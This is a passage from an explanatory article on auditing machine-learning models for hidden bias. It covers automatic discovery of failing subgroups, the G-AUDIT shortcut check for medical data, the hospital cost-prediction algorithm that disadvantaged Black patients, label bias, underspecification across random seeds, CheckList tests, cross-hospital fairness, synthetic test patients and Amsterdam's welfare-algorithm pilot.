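Some newer methods include such a check. *GH-ESD* (2025), partly by researchers at Apple, uses a language model to propose where an image model might fail. A second model finds images that fit each proposal, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. *HiBug2* (2025) found that correcting one failing group also improved results for groups that shared some of its features, so a long list of failing groups may reflect only a few underlying faults.

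Progress is hard to measure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports better results than Domino on 886 public test cases from Domino's researchers, for all three kinds of group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also scores methods by how well they recover groups that someone has already labelled. These tests compare methods fairly, but they do not measure how often a method finds a weakness nobody knew about.

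### Checking medical data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool that checks data for possible shortcuts before anyone has trained a model (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). It scores every recorded trait on utility, which is how much the trait reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a program can work out the trait from the image. A trait that scores high on both could become a shortcut.

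Utility is based on mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the trait is known. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show a collapsed lung, including 90% of those with a drain and 10% of those without. Knowing whether there is a drain then removes about 53% of the uncertainty. The researchers measure detectability by training a model to predict the trait and testing it on images it has not seen.

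They tried G-AUDIT on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Recorded trait | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions matter because they can reveal which clinic or camera produced the photograph. Both remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example from Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers. Cancer clinics often place a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. If a patient then photographs a malignant mole with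 a phone and no ruler, the model may miss the cancer.

The utility scores are low, but the researchers estimate that a shortcut of this strength could reduce a model's AUC by about 0.2. They marked the images with an artificial cue as informative as the real trait, trained a model on them, and tested it on images where the cue always pointed to the wrong answer. The estimate is a worst case, because real cues are rarely so visible or so consistently misleading.

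A low utility score for skin colour means only that skin colour reveals little about the labels in this collection. A model could still be less accurate for darker skin because it was trained on too few examples.

Drenkow and colleagues say that their tool, G-AUDIT, would have detected the chest-drain shortcut automatically, but it could have done so only if someone had recorded the drains. The NIH collection had no such record. The tool could still be useful in hospitals, which often record the scanner, the ward and the date even if they do not label what an image shows.

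### Groups with too few errors to find

The main objection to automatic discovery is that it finds only groups with enough errors in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images. *AutoSlicer* (2022) skips groups below a minimum size, partly to make the search faster. If a test set contains three patients with a rare condition and the model is wrong about all of them, these methods will probably miss the pattern.

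Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, calculate how strong the evidence must be for Bias Scan. For a 5% risk of a false alarm in a large test set, a score above this threshold is enough:

0.202 × M + 0.86 × √M

M is the number of different combinations of traits in the data. With 100 combinations, the threshold is about 29. The earlier group, whose predicted rate was 40% and actual rate was 20%, would need about 315 members to reach it. With 1,000 combinations, the group would need about 2,500 members. Recording more traits therefore lets testers describe more groups but makes each one harder to detect. The threshold is conservative, and simulations can justify a lower one, as they did for the 202 women in the COMPAS data.

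Ravishankar and colleagues also partly answer the objection. The threshold does not rise with the number of people tested, but a mistreated group's score does, so with enough data the scan will detect any bias of this kind. This helps little with a condition that a hospital sees twice a year, because the data accumulate too slowly.

Testers can instead look for rare cases on purpose. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) used images of unusual anatomy to expose weaknesses in models that interpret both pictures and text. A language model can also suggest groups that have produced few errors so far, as in *GH-ESD*, and testers can then collect more examples of them. G-AUDIT examines the data before training, so it doesn't need any errors to work from. But testers still have to think of the rare case or have a record of the trait.

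Methods that search for errors also depend on the labels, because they detect a mistake only when a prediction and its label disagree. In the bone X-rays, 40% of the images with degenerative joint disease were originally labeled normal. If a model also classifies those images as normal, its predictions match the labels and the search finds no errors among them.

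## A hospital algorithm predicted its target well, and the target was biased

Some of the bone X-rays had the wrong labels, but even an accurate label can mislead if it records something other than what the decision should depend on. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in commercial software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. But less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

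### How the algorithm chose patients

The extra care came from programmes that give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments with their doctors. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Because nobody can observe that benefit in advance, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers commonly use the future cost of a patient's care to measure need. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

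Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, who received primary care at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

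Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial software this closely. This team had the algorithm's scores, the costs that followed and the patients' medical records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

### Why the cost predictions looked fair

A common way to check a score for bias is to ask whether it means the same thing for each group:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

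R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E is the average outcome among people with that score. With cost as the outcome, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, care for Black patients cost an average of $5,147 the next year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The algorithm failed the same check when the outcome was illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

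An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition if the patient is White and $1,500 if the patient is Black. A model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $7,000.

| Chronic conditions | White patient's cost, predicted and actual | Selected? | Black patient's cost, predicted and actual | Selected? |
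|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | No | $4,500 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,000 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,500 | Yes |

Comparing predicted and actual costs shows no error for either race. A tester has to count patients' health conditions to see that a Black patient needs five to qualify, while a White patient needs four.

At the real hospital, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Leaving race out of the algorithm did not prevent the bias, probably because the previous year's costs already reflected the lower spending.

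Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. White patients therefore exceeded that cutoff at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients, an impact ratio that would suggest bias against White patients under the four-fifths rule.

Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings supported the count of conditions. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. The difference in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates, according to earlier research cited in the study.

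Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to find transport, childcare or time off work, and that distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

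### How much the choice of label mattered

The researchers estimated the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital could not expect so large a change in practice, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the scores were meant to predict. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

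| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. A developer who looked only at these accuracy measures could have justified any of the three, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last.

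Even a hospital that cared only about money would do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, because the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs also selected more Black patients. Predicting total costs is not unreasonable, since one purpose of the programmes is to save money and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the most scope for savings.

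Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level, keeping each level's enrolment rate the same, their share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

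### What the manufacturer and the industry did next

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In an experiment on past data, the researchers and the company then kept the model and inputs but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The researchers, who worked with the company without pay, hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

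The study did not name the algorithm or its developer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment on the findings. The problem extended beyond one company, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer supported using algorithms to help patients before they need a hospital, but said that many of those in use had "this huge bias". He returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a KFF podcast episode about how far the industry has come since his study. Hospitals reported more testing for bias in 2024 than in 2023, but this algorithm would have passed a test that compared its predictions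 only with costs.

### Why more data and finer subgroups do not help

Test labels usually come from the same process as training labels, so if that process understates one group's needs, both sets of labels will too. A model that reproduces the understatement scores well on the test, and one that predicted need correctly would appear to overestimate that group's costs.

In the invented example, the measured error is zero for ten patients and would still be zero for ten million, so a larger sample would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion. The measured error is also zero for every subgroup, including Black women and Black men over 60.

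Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, used seven public datasets to compare the harm from biased labels with the harm from having too few members of a group in the training data. In some experiments they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged so they could measure damage that a developer with biased test labels would miss. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points.

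| Prediction and disadvantaged group | No change | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, people who are not White | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

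Changing a fifth of the positive labels did at least as much harm as removing the whole group. In six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of training than when it was included with these biased labels, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Collecting more records from a group may therefore not help if the new labels have the same bias. These results concern training data, and testers still need enough people from each group to measure its error rate.

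Label bias did the most harm where the other data revealed who belonged to the group whose labels were biased. A program could identify women almost perfectly from the chest X-rays, so a model could learn to underdiagnose only women. In the employment data, race was harder to infer, and the biased labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups.

The study is limited because its "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data, whose labels may already have been biased. For instance, one dataset's record of whether defendants reoffended depends partly on whom police arrest.

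Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside data. If a model separates positive from negative cases less well in one group, that group's labels may contain errors. This can work when the errors are scattered among similar people, because such errors make the labels harder to predict. It would probably not have worked for the hospital algorithm, whose cost labels were biased in a way the model could predict.

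### When a gap between groups is misleading

Biased labels can hide a model's unfairness. A fair model can also look unfair, even with accurate labels and plentiful, representative data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model will generally have different error rates for groups whose risks differ.

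Suppose that in every group, a disease affects 60% of people with a certain risk factor and 10% of people without it. A model flags everyone with the risk factor.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the risk factor | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 86% |

Group B's false positive rate is three times as high because more of its healthy members have the risk factor. The model treats people with the same risk alike, so a hospital could equalise the rates only by treating such people differently or by ignoring what it knows about their risk.

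Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing each group with the whole population after reweighting the population to match that group's mix of people. If a tester reweights the population so that half have the risk factor, the population's false positive rate becomes 31%, the same as Group B's, so the difference in risk factors explains the whole gap. In tests on American census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial groups when the model predicted high income than when it predicted public health insurance.

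The tester has to choose what to reweight by based on what causes the difference. Reweighting by people's characteristics works if the same characteristics carry the same risk in every group. If a disease has the same signs in every group but is more common in some, reweighting by who has the disease works, provided the model does not use group membership. Often neither condition holds. A very poor model can also pass, because reweighting cannot always separate a model's mistakes from differences between populations.

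The method also assumes that the labels are accurate. Reweighting by the score amounts to the same check that the hospital algorithm's cost predictions roughly passed. Pfohl and colleagues warn that testers cannot detect from the data alone that an outcome was measured with bias, unless they know what form the bias takes.

### Choosing a second outcome measure

Comparing the scores with a different outcome measure revealed the bias at the hospital. A useful second measure is closer to the purpose of the decision than the label is, and comes from a different process. Blood pressure meets both conditions fairly well, because it matters to a patient's health and a reading does not depend on what anyone spent on treatment.

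Other measures of health can share some of the label's bias. The count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often are less likely to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, and White patients averaged 4.9. The count may therefore have missed more of Black patients' illnesses, and the real gap in health may have been wider than one condition. Laboratory results have a similar weakness because they exist only for patients who were tested.

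None of these measures shows who would benefit from the programme. Extra appointments may not help some very sick patients, but they might help a healthier patient avoid a crisis. A hospital could measure the benefit by choosing at random which eligible patients to offer places and comparing the two groups' results, but that would take time and mean withholding the programme from the rest.

### Relabelling a sample, and stating assumptions

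When the records contain no good second measure, experts can judge a sample of cases again. A radiologist did this for the bone X-rays. For the hospital algorithm, doctors could read the full records of Black and White patients with scores near the cut-off and rate each patient's needs, without seeing the scores or costs.

The sample doesn't need to be large. If the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of about 2.5, roughly 100 patients of each race would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one condition. But reviewers can judge only what the records contain, and they may be biased themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently.

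Testers can also correct the label based on an assumption about how it was produced. In the invented example, the hospital spends 75% as much on a Black patient as on a White patient with the same condition. Dividing Black patients' costs by 0.75 would give equally ill patients the same score. If the true figure were 90%, the same correction would favour Black patients over equally ill White patients. Testers would need an independent measure of health to know which figure was right.

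A related problem arises when labels exist for only some people, as when a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, point out that fairness measures calculated from such data can have errors that do not shrink as the data grow. Their method combines the labelled cases with unlabelled records that represent everyone, but it removes the error completely only if it makes correct assumptions about how the labelled cases were selected.

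A hospital can check a patient's health directly, for example by measuring blood pressure again, but some fields may have no better measure than the biased one. Obermeyer and colleagues note that crime figures reflect where police look, and that supervisors' ratings of employees can be biased by race and sex. Labels from past fraud investigations, which Amsterdam used for its welfare algorithm, can have the same problem, and the city has no independent record of fraud that nobody investigated.

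## Models that tie on the test set can differ under stress tests

Even with accurate labels, a good model and a bad one may score the same on a test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models in the same way on the same data, changing only the random number that training starts from. The models in each set scored almost the same on the usual test, but they differed in how well they handled photographs from an unfamiliar camera, or in how strongly they linked jobs with men or women.

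### How different rules can get the same score

Suppose a lender tests two rules on 10,000 past borrowers. Rule A approves anyone who has been in the same job for two years, and Rule B approves anyone who has lived at the same address for two years. The rules produce the same decision for 9,900 borrowers. The other 100 have changed either their job or their home in the past two years, but not both.

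| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Rule A's errors | Rule B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 9,900 | 9,000 | 500 | 500 |
| New job, same home | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Same job, new home | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,080 | 550 | 550 |

Both rules have an error rate of 5.5%, so the lender has no reason to prefer either based on the test. But seasonal workers who change jobs every year and stay in the same home would do much better under Rule B. If they repay as often as the 50 job changers in the test, Rule A is wrong about 80% of them and Rule B about 20%.

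A neural network can learn either kind of rule. A number called the seed determines the random starting values of the network's adjustable numbers and the random order of the training records. Training then reduces the error step by step, and different seeds can lead to different formulas that handle common cases equally well. The rare cases on which the formulas disagree hardly affect the error. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models with equally good test results.

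Any model trained on those X-rays could reduce its errors by relying on the chest drains. In the lender's data, by contrast, neither rule has an advantage, so the lender gets one or the other by chance.

### What changed when only the seed changed

The largest of the image experiments, in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), used fifty copies of a standard model that classifies everyday photographs. The paper describes the copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs as practically equal. The researchers then pixelated or blurred the photographs, or changed their contrast or brightness. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the originals. A copy that did well on one kind of altered photograph did not necessarily do well on another. The problem remained when the researchers started from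 a larger model already trained on 300 million images.

The team also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The stress test included pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The models' results varied more on those pictures than the usual test suggested they would. A clinic with that camera could therefore have received a better or worse model depending on the random seed used in training.

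The evidence on skin colour is weaker. Ten models that identify skin conditions from photographs had similar overall accuracy, and their results differed by more than sampling noise would explain for only one skin type, type IV, which is fairly dark (p = 0.03). Because several types were tested, one result at that level could be due to chance. In addition, people who were not dermatologists estimated the skin types from photographs and probably got some wrong.

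The differences were much clearer for language. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from scratch five times on general text. From each version they then trained 20 models for each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are. The researchers checked, for example, whether a model rated a sentence about a nurse as closer to the same sentence about a woman than about a man. They then calculated how closely these preferences followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect match. For the other task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who trained one model and checked only its test score would not know where in these ranges the model fell.

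### What this means for measuring bias

An audit of a single model usually reports a margin of error that allows for chance in who was included in the test, but not for chance in training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech model that differ only in their random seed. The model performed worst for Black speakers, and for them the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error that an audit of a single version would have reported.

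An audit can still be right about the one model people will use, but its result may not hold after the developer retrains that model, even on the same data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences in group fairness between training runs. It also describes models with nearly equal accuracy that give the same person conflicting decisions.

Random variation can also make a remedy look effective. If a developer retrains a model to reduce bias and the gap between groups narrows, a new random seed alone might have narrowed it just as much. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) similarly argues that differences between seeds in medical imaging raise the amount of evidence needed to show that one model is better than another. The developer could train several versions with the remedy and several without,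 then compare the two sets.

When many models can reach the same test score, a developer can train ten, put them all through a stress test, and keep the one that treats groups most equally, with little or no loss of accuracy. If the stress test is small, though, the chosen model's result will be partly luck, so the developer should check it again on new examples.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into three kinds. One of them, the stratified test, is the same as subgroup analysis, such as the comparison of skin types.

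A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it processes in use. Testers can collect examples from the new setting or imitate the change, for instance by blurring pictures, though real pictures from a poor camera may differ in other ways too.

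A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and compares the two results. The BERT experiment exchanged "man" and "woman", and researchers also swap the names on otherwise identical CVs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only whether the change should affect it. Changing only one feature is harder with photographs than with words, because replacing one person's photograph with another's can also change the lighting and background. This may have affected the tests of Twitter's cropping tool.

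### How CheckList made such tests routine

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted methods that programmers use to test ordinary software. Their tool, CheckList, gives the tester a grid. The rows are abilities that a language system needs, such as handling negation, names, spelling mistakes and changes over time, and one row is for fairness. The columns are three types of test:

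- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious answer.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the result, such as replacing one person's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the result one way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for instance, should not make its rating more positive.

Testers write a template, which is a sentence with gaps, and list words for each gap. A program then produces every combination, and a language model can suggest more words. One template can produce hundreds of sentences, which helps testers find cases where a system handles "didn't love" but not "can't say I love".

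The researchers used CheckList to test commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classified text as positive, negative or neutral. The figures are from November 2019, and tests the following April gave similar results.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
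| Sentences like "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

Today's language models handle sentences like these easily, but the results show how much an ordinary test can miss. A research model based on BERT correctly rated 91.5% of the sentences with a negation in a standard test set, but failed 84.8% of the simple sentences in the last row of the table. Most of the standard sentences presumably contained other clues to the answer, so a model could do well on them without handling negation properly.

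The name test shows that a different name could change a rating. It was not designed to measure bias, so it does not show whether names common in one ethnic group received worse ratings. The fairness test used sentences such as "I am a black woman", which the three commercial systems always rated as neutral. The BERT model always rated these sentences as negative when they contained "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist", and as positive when they contained "Asian" or "straight".

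Another model, which answered questions about a short text, scored high on a standard test. Given a sentence such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was, it wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the roles were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries, it wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4% of the time. A single error rate for negation would have hidden this stereotype.

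Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such tests does not make a model fair, and they describe the commercial systems as just "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

### Whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital

For hospitals, the most useful shifted test is to try a model on another hospital's patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models differed in the condition they were trained to detect, the training method, the settings and the random seed, and many used techniques meant to reduce bias. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the share of ill patients a model missed.

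Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a condition with a trait, such as fluid around the lungs with age. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The relationship was stronger in the other eight, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid and age.

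One model was trained on X-rays taken in Stanford, California, to recognise patients with nothing wrong. There, it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between the sexes.

Some of these changes may have little to do with the model, though they matter just as much to a patient whose illness is missed. Hospitals label X-rays differently, and even the best possible model can have different error rates for groups whose risks differ.

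Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose between models. Across 42 combinations of collection, condition and trait, the gap elsewhere was smaller on average when they picked the model whose internal description of an X-ray revealed least about the patient's age, sex or race than when they picked the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. They measured how much a description revealed by training a second program to guess those traits from it. A model that does not encode these traits cannot use them as shortcuts, which may fail at a hospital with different patients. The rule improves the odds of a small gap elsewhere but does not replace a test on local patients. When the study came out, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical models outside the place where they were built.

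Accuracy and fairness can also diverge in intensive care. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* describes models that were trained to predict patient deaths in one region of the United States and tested in another. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but the gap between minority and majority patients in the share of deaths missed was typically about 4 percentage points. The gap averaged 8 points for models moved from the Northeast to the West, but it varied so much that some comparisons showed no gap or a reversed one.

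### Synthetic patients for rare groups

Most test sets contain too few members of a rare group for a stress test on that group, so some researchers now create artificial examples. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) did this for chest scans of patients with and without COVID-19 in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They further trained Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, on 62,829 real images labelled with each patient's age, sex and diagnosis. The program starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture matching the description remains. After the extra training, the researchers could generate thousands of images of a specific group, such as women over 80 with COVID-19.

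To see whether these images worked as a test, they tested the same diagnostic models on three sets of images: a large set of real images, a small set of the size a hospital might have, and the synthetic images. They treated the result from the large set as the truth. The table shows how far the other two results were from it on average, on an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

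| Group's size in the small real set | Error of the small real set | Error of the synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 images | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 images or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Synthetic images gave the better estimate for small groups but the worse one for larger groups. Each scan consists of many images, so 1,500 images come from only about 17 patients.

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, describes synthetic records of intensive care patients, with hourly readings such as heart rate and blood pressure for 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. In 72% to 84% of these groups, depending on the database and the prediction, the synthetic patients gave a more accurate estimate of a model's performance than a small sample of real patients.

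Both comparisons probably make the synthetic data look better than it is. About 70% of the scans in the large real set came from the collection used to train the image generator. All the intensive care patients used as the reference came from the generator's training data, so the synthetic patients may have matched the reference partly because the generator was trained on it. The image generator was also trained on almost four times as many real images as the small test set contained. A hospital with that many spare labelled images could test its model on them instead. A fairer comparison would train the generator only on the data a hospital has when it is short of patients.

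Researchers check synthetic data for realism in several ways. They can train a program to tell real records from synthetic ones, and if it succeeds, that suggests the synthetic records are not realistic enough. This check is useful, but the synthetic intensive care records that were hardest to tell from real ones did not make the best test set. Comparing the same model's scores on real and synthetic patients is more informative, but this works only for groups with enough real patients, and those groups have the least need for synthetic data.

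Another check is whether an image shows the kind of patient requested. In the chest scans, a separate program identified the requested sex about 85% of the time but the requested age band, out of five, only 33% to 37% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Age may be hard to see in a single image. But if many of the images meant to show women over 80 look like images of younger women, a model's results on them are weak evidence of how well it works for women over 80.

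Generators are also least reliable for rare groups. Ibrahim and colleagues note that generators tend to smooth out unusual patterns and preserve common ones. A generator whose training data include five women over 80 can produce records for 10,000 more, but those records are still based on the original five and on patients unlike them. The usual formulas would treat the 10,000 as independent people and give a margin of error that is far too small. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites research that found this problem when analysts treated synthetic data as real.

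*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) gives advice on artificial research participants that would also suit tests of medical models. Testers should choose the subgroups before they look at any synthetic data, and report the worst group's result as well as the average. If they have data from only a few real people, they should use it to correct the synthetic estimate instead of training the generator further. For now, synthetic patients are more useful for choosing which groups to investigate than for showing that a model is safe for them.

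### Weaknesses nobody has thought of

Stress tests cover only the conditions someone thinks to test, so they can miss a weakness involving a new camera, a dialect or a combination of traits. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that covering everything that matters is a major challenge.

A good list of abilities to test helps people find more faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience of language software two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Those who received a list found 5.5, and those who also had templates for writing tests found 6.2. But testers who rely on a list can overlook whatever it leaves out, and nobody knows how many faults all three groups missed.

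Testers can also look for cases on which equally good models disagree, without naming a weakness first. In the lender example, comparing the two rules would pick out the 100 borrowers who had changed only their job or only their home. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) applies this idea to groups of hospital patients, but its results were unstable. The share of groups flagged rose from 5.7% when comparing two models to 42.4% when comparing five. The ranking of groups from most to least affected was also almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the ranking in a second set of patients.

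Another approach, described in *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, is to train several models so that each has to rely on different features of the data, most of which ordinary training would miss. This can reveal rules that the developer had not considered, but not which of them will work in a new setting, because they may all do well on the usual test set.

None of these comparisons can find a fault that every model shares. For instance, models that all rely on chest drains may miss the same untreated patients, so comparing their results would show no difference. The automatic searches for failing groups described earlier can sometimes find such a fault.

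The list of tests therefore has to grow as people discover new failures. D'Amour and Heller point out that it also has to change, because the demands on a system and the world around it change. The Microsoft team behind the system in the CheckList study was already adding new examples to its tests after fixing faults that it or its customers had found. When Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team, it wrote about 20 new tests and still found many faults it had not known about.

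## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm passed its bias test and failed its pilot

A pilot tries a system on a limited number of real cases, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for in a stress test. In 2023 Amsterdam ran a pilot of Smart Check, an algorithm that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. An early version had wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city corrected it, and the new version passed the city's bias test. But in the pilot it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city stopped the project that November.

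Few governments have tested a system like this so thoroughly. France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam gave the journalists its model and code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, returning only the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists had to trust the officials to run the tests and report the totals accurately. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, but the differences did not change the main results.

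### How Smart Check chose applications

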